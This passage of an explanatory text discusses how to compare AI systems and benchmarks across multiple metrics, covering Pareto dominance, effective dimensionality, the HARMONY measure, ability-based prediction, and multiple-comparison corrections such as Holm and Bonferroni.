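| DPR | 31.7 | 146 ms | $6.78 |
| ColBERTv2-S | 39.4 | 206 ms | $9.58 |
| ColBERTv2-M | 39.7 | 321 ms | $14.90 |
| ColBERTv2-L | 39.7 | 459 ms | $21.30 |

*When Metrics Disagree* (2026) says that one system dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. BT-SPLADE-L dominates DPR because it is more accurate, faster and cheaper. ColBERTv2-M dominates ColBERTv2-L because it is just as accurate, but faster and cheaper. A builder who cares only about these three criteria can drop DPR and ColBERTv2-L without choosing weights or exchange rates. Both remain dominated if another system is added to the comparison.

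Dominance depends on the test conditions. On a server with 16 processors, DPR takes 19 ms and costs $2.97, while BT-SPLADE-L takes 33 ms and costs $5.38, so DPR is not eliminated. Dominance also depends on the list of criteria. ColBERTv2-L finds a relevant passage in its first ten results for 69.7% of queries, against 69.6% for ColBERTv2-M, and adding this measure as a fourth criterion would be enough to keep ColBERTv2-L from being eliminated. With twenty criteria, almost every system will be best at something, and dominance will eliminate very few.

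Minimum levels narrow the choice further. If the application must respond within 100 ms, only BM25 and BT-SPLADE-L qualify on the smaller server, and BT-SPLADE-L is far more accurate. If it needs an accuracy of at least 39, ColBERTv2-S is the cheapest option. Like the gates used in grading answers, minimum levels prevent a good result on one metric from making up for an unacceptable result on another. They also don't depend on units, since 100 ms and 0.1 seconds exclude the same systems.

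The weakness of required levels is their sharp cut-off. Raising the required accuracy from 39 to 39.5 excludes ColBERTv2-S and increases the cost by 56%, for a gain of 0.3 points. Levels should therefore come from a real limit, such as the memory of a phone, and a builder should also look at systems that narrowly miss them.

Neither method ranks every system. Santhanam and colleagues favour the Dynascore for public leaderboards because a weighted score does rank them all, though the winner changes with the weights. In their tests across several servers, ColBERTv2-M won with the default weights, ColBERTv2-S won when cost counted as much as accuracy, and BM25 won only when accuracy had almost no weight. *When Metrics Disagree* picks the option closest to an ideal one with the best possible score on every criterion. But it first rescales each criterion across the available options, so the result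 again depends on which options are included.

The final comparison may be simple enough for a builder to make directly. On the smaller server, ColBERTv2-S is 1.4 points more accurate than BT-SPLADE-L, but it takes 160 ms longer per query and costs $7.43 more per million queries.

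## How much extra information many scores contain

Accuracy, speed and cost are different things, so a builder choosing a search system learns something from each. But many published lists contain only test results, and models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. If they nearly always do, a list of twelve results adds little information to their average.

### The case for one number

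*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the 96 model configurations on a public leaderboard that had results on all twelve benchmarks in July 2026. A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, yet they correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with each other. One weighted combination of the twelve accounted for 79.4% of the variance in the scores. Similarly, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

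Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, turn this overlap into a number, effective dimensionality (ED). They first find the direction along which models differ most, which is usually something like general ability. The next direction is the one, uncorrelated with the first, along which models differ most in what remains, and so on. If $v_i$ is the variance along direction $i$,

$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

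If two directions each hold half the variance, ED is 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2.0. If one holds 90% and the other 10%, ED is 1/(0.81 + 0.01) = 1.22, so the second direction adds little.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models by the company Hugging Face, reported six scores for each of 4,576 models. Those scores had an ED of about 1.7. Two of the six, BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in 14 subjects), had a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changed it by 0.30. By the same formula, Zhu's twelve benchmarks have an ED of only 1.5 to 1.6.

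Dividing a test by subject may add even less information. MMLU-Pro's 14 subject scores have an ED of 1.1, and its mathematics and physics scores have a rank correlation of 0.99. Another benchmark has 20 categories of function calling, in which a model operates other software. Sha and Zhao could sort these categories into seven groups, one of which contained simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript.

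An average of two overlapping tests also loses very little. If two tests have the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$, their average correlates with each of them at

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho}{2}}$$

For $\rho = 0.96$, the average of BBH and MMLU-Pro has a correlation of 0.99 with each test. A reader who sees only the average can rank the models on either test almost perfectly.

### What effective dimensionality leaves out

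Sha and Zhao treat ED as a quick screening tool that gives an upper limit, and warn against reading it as a count of skills. Right-or-wrong scores inflate it. BigCodeBench, a programming test, has an ED of 29, but only eight of its directions stand out from randomly shuffled data, and only two or three reappear when different models are used.

ED also depends on the number and strength of the models compared. With 10 models instead of 153, BigCodeBench's ED falls from 29 to 7. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, ED is 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. A builder choosing among the strongest models may therefore learn more from the separate scores than the overall ED of 1.7 suggests.

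Even the sign of a correlation can depend on which models are included. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of about 0.5. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to model size. But adjusting for size leaves the correlation at 0.32 in the full set and −0.63 in the subset, so how the 188 models were chosen probably matters more.

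A high correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure the same skill, because developers may have improved two different skills at the same time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first direction accounted for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. This raises the ED from about 1.2 to 1.9. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is at most a hint that the overlap can weaken.

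For a builder, the most important thing ED omits is the level of each score. ED subtracts each task's average before comparing models, so it ignores whether a task is easy or hard for all of them. If every coreference system scores exactly 50 points lower on nominals than on names, the two scores correlate perfectly and have an ED of 1, but someone who needs at least 60% on nominals still has to see the nominal score. Redundancy in ranking systems is therefore no reason to hide a score that has to reach a minimum.

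### Measuring what an average hides

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) examines whether a benchmark's total score represents performance on its parts. Its example is a biology test that covers microbes, animals and plants. If most of the questions are about microbes and a model is good only at those, its total score wrongly suggests broad knowledge of biology.

Their measure, HARMONY, starts from the share of questions in each part, $w_i$, and the model's accuracy on it, $a_i$. With $\mu$ as the model's overall accuracy and $k$ as the number of parts,

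$$p_i \propto w_i \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i - \mu}{b}\right)^2\right), \qquad \text{HARMONY} = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The $p_i$ add up to 1. A part gets a small $p_i$ if it has few questions or if its accuracy is far from the overall accuracy. HARMONY is 1 when all the $p_i$ are equal and approaches 0 as one $p_i$ approaches 1. The setting $b$ is 1.48 times the median distance of the accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 0.02.

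Applying the formula to four invented results for the biology test reveals two problems.

| Share of questions | Accuracy on each part | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 70%, 70%, 70% | 1.00 |
| equal | 72%, 70%, 68% | 0.98 |
| equal | 90%, 70%, 50% | 0.98 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 70%, 70%, 70% | 0.58 |

The second and third models get the same HARMONY, although the gap between their best and worst parts is 4 points for one and 40 for the other. This happens because $b$ grows with the spread of the accuracies. The last model gets by far the lowest value even though every part scores 70%, the same as its total. A builder therefore can't use HARMONY to judge how far the parts' accuracies are from the total. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend it as a supplement to the separate scores, which show the 40-point gap directly.

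Their experiment is more informative than the measure. They computed HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice tests, dividing each test into parts by grouping questions that a model treats similarly. They then removed questions from over-represented groups. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, stayed about the same, while accuracy on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, shifted substantially and often significantly. So the PubMedQA total depended partly on the mix of questions. But they removed more questions from tests with low HARMONY, which could by itself make those totals move more.

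Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, designed a benchmark to measure many competencies separately. They had language models write 1,854 questions from the chapters of five textbooks on machine learning and finance, and linked each question to a specific competency. On many of the machine learning competencies, models ranked differently than they did by average score.

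Islam and colleagues conclude that the average masks meaningful differences, but chance could explain many of these. They tested only six commercial and six open models, and swapping three pairs of adjacent models in a ranking of six lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.83. Chapters also average only 22 questions, which gives a model with a true accuracy of 70% a standard error of about 10 points, so adjacent models will often swap places by chance. The results for broader areas, which pool several chapters, are more convincing. One open model did well in most areas of machine learning but came last among the open models on online and sequential learning.

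### Predicting unseen questions from 35 abilities

Zhang and colleagues offer a more demanding test of their set of 35 mathematical abilities. If the abilities are real, they should predict how a model does on questions not used to estimate them. A language model first listed the abilities each question needs, with experts checking its work. A statistical model then estimated the 41 models' abilities from nine tenths of the questions and predicted their answers to the rest.

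The predictions had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89. AUC is the chance that a question the model got right received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong, so guessing gives 0.50. When the abilities came from one test and the questions from another, the AUC was still 0.77 to 0.86. A method with only one general ability had an AUC of 0.50.

The baseline in that last comparison is very weak. Zhang and colleagues gave every unseen question the same neutral difficulty, so the one-ability method had to predict the same probability for all of them and could only score 0.50. The 35-ability method used each question's topic. If calculus is harder than arithmetic for every model, using the topic improves the predictions even when all the models have the same strengths and weaknesses. A fairer baseline would predict each model's answers from the average abilities of the other 40. Without it, we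 know that the abilities help to separate easy questions from hard ones, but not how well they capture the differences between models.

They also found that the ability estimates correlated across tests, with a median of 0.66. Again, a single general ability could produce this, since a strong model would get high estimates for everything on both tests. The evidence for separate abilities would be stronger if estimates of the same ability correlated more across tests than estimates of different abilities.

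### Close models and the whole field

Separate scores can be useful even when they correlate highly, because the correlations are usually calculated across a very wide range of models. Suppose two tests each have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, and their correlation is 0.96. Each score is the sum of a general part, which both tests share, and a part specific to that test. The general part accounts for 96% of the variance of 400, or 384, and the specific part for the other 16, so their standard deviations are 19.6 and 4 points.

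A builder's shortlist contains models of similar general ability. If the standard deviation of the general part is only a fifth as large among them, its variance falls to 15.4, while the variance of the specific part stays at 16. The correlation is then 15.4/31.4, or 0.49. With normally distributed scores, the same two tests agree on the order of about 91% of pairs of models in the whole field but only 66% on the shortlist.

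The calculation assumes that the specific part is as large among similar models as in the whole field, which may not be true for every pair of tests. For example, BBH and MMLU-Pro still correlated at 0.88 or more in seven subgroups, although those subgroups also covered wide ranges of ability.

Real results show a similar contrast. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) predicted how models would rank on each of 14 benchmarks from their results on the others. Over 605 configurations, the mean rank correlation with the actual results was 0.904. They later paired recent, fairly strong models ranked within three places of each other and used eight benchmarks to predict which model in each pair would do better on a ninth. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 69% when they used only four benchmarks. The typical gap between the two models on the ninth benchmark was 6.5 percentage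 points, so some of the wrong predictions might well matter to a builder.

Random error adds to the problem. *FlavourBench* (2026), a cooking test with 534 tasks, repeatedly ranked its models on random halves of the tasks. The typical rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.952, but the same model came first in only 46.1% of the halves. When two scores rank a pair of close models differently, the difference may therefore reflect different skills or just a different sample of questions.

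Progress over time also makes correlations between scores look stronger than they are for a builder choosing among models released in the same month. In Zhu's data, release date alone explained half of the variation in the leading factor, since newer models tend to be better at everything.

Zhu also tested how much the extra dimensions improve prediction. For each of the four work benchmarks, Zhu predicted a model's score from its scores on the other eleven benchmarks, summarised as either one general factor or three factors. With linear methods, which were the most accurate, using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by 0.037, where the scores have a variance of 1. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. The extra information therefore seems real but small on average, which is a fair argument for a single score when nobody has a particular use in mind.

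### False alarms among many comparisons

The more separate scores a developer compares, the more differences will appear by chance. A significance test at the 5% level reports a difference in 5% of cases where none exists. If someone compares two equally good systems on 29 classes, as many as Gatti and colleagues used for coreference, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

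$$1 - 0.95^{29} = 0.77$$

On average there will be 1.45 of them. A developer who sees one significant difference among 29 has hardly any reason to believe it.

Real comparisons are seldom independent, which usually lowers the chance of a false alarm somewhat. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Comparing every pair takes six tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26%. In the simulation, it was 19%, still almost four times the intended 5%.

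The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 29 comparisons, each p-value has to be below 0.0017. The Holm correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/29, the next with 0.05/28 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Mandujano Reyes applied both to six small open models with similar scores on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of the three was borderline, because a second reasonable method gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether the models differ at all, and comparing pairs only if they do.

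In one of Lin and Lin's analyses, adding more benchmarks improved predictions by 0.024, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.050. The interval excludes zero, so the gain looks significant on its own, but after a Holm correction for the twenty comparisons they made, the p-value was 0.61.

The correction has to cover every comparison a developer makes. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing models, corrects for all 36 pairs among nine models, although the discussion of its results covers only the eight pairs that are adjacent in the ranking. Similarly, a developer who looks at 29 classes and reports the three most interesting needs to correct for 29 comparisons.

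Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. With 29 comparisons under Bonferroni, a difference has to be about 60% larger to count as significant. A developer who only wants to know which classes to examine next can use the looser Benjamini–Hochberg correction. As *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains, this correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences instead of the chance of having any. The developer can then test on new texts to find out which of the differences are real.

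### Before adding a criterion

A developer should first ask what anyone would do differently after seeing the new score. If an application requires a minimum score, as with emergency advice in a medical system, the score should be reported even if it correlates strongly with the others. If the score is only used to help rank systems, its overlap with existing scores matters.

Sha and Zhao suggest adding a test only if its correlation with every existing test is below 0.7, and they treat anything above 0.9 as redundant. They also suggest recalculating the correlations every quarter as new models appear. The thresholds are reasonable starting points, but the models should resemble those that builders will choose between, and the sample must be large enough. With 16 models, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.8. With 100 models, the range is 0.34 to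 0.63.

*ProactBench* (2026) introduced three new criteria, including Recovery. Across 16 models, Recovery correlated significantly with three of six existing benchmarks before a Holm correction and with none after it. This could mean Recovery measures something new, but 16 models are too few to tell.

A low correlation can also come from noise. Suppose a new criterion measures the same skill as an old one, but has so few test items that two versions of it with different items would correlate at only 0.5. If two versions of the old criterion would correlate at 0.9, the expected correlation between new and old is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.9}$, or 0.67. The new criterion would pass the 0.7 check although it adds only random error. To guard against this, a developer can split the new test items into two halves and check whether both rank the models similarly. If they don't, the criterion needs more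 items before the developer can tell whether it is redundant.

A redundant test can be worth running, because a second measurement of the same skill reduces random error. Lin and Lin found that using all the suitable benchmarks, instead of a selected ten, raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.804 to 0.839. But near-duplicates can get too much weight in an average. When Lin and Lin added four copies of a benchmark, models moved by an average of 1.95 places if every entry had equal weight, and by 0.63 places if benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight. Under the second rule, an original and four identical copies each count for about a fifth as much as a single benchmark would.

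Sharing weight worked less well when many models had results for only some of the copies. When each copy had results for a quarter of the models, sharing weight moved models by 0.76 places, compared with 0.68 for equal weights. Lin and Lin reduced the movement to 0.15 places by calculating the weights separately for each model from the benchmarks it had results for. A developer whose table has many gaps should do the same, or leave the near-duplicate out of the average and report it separately.
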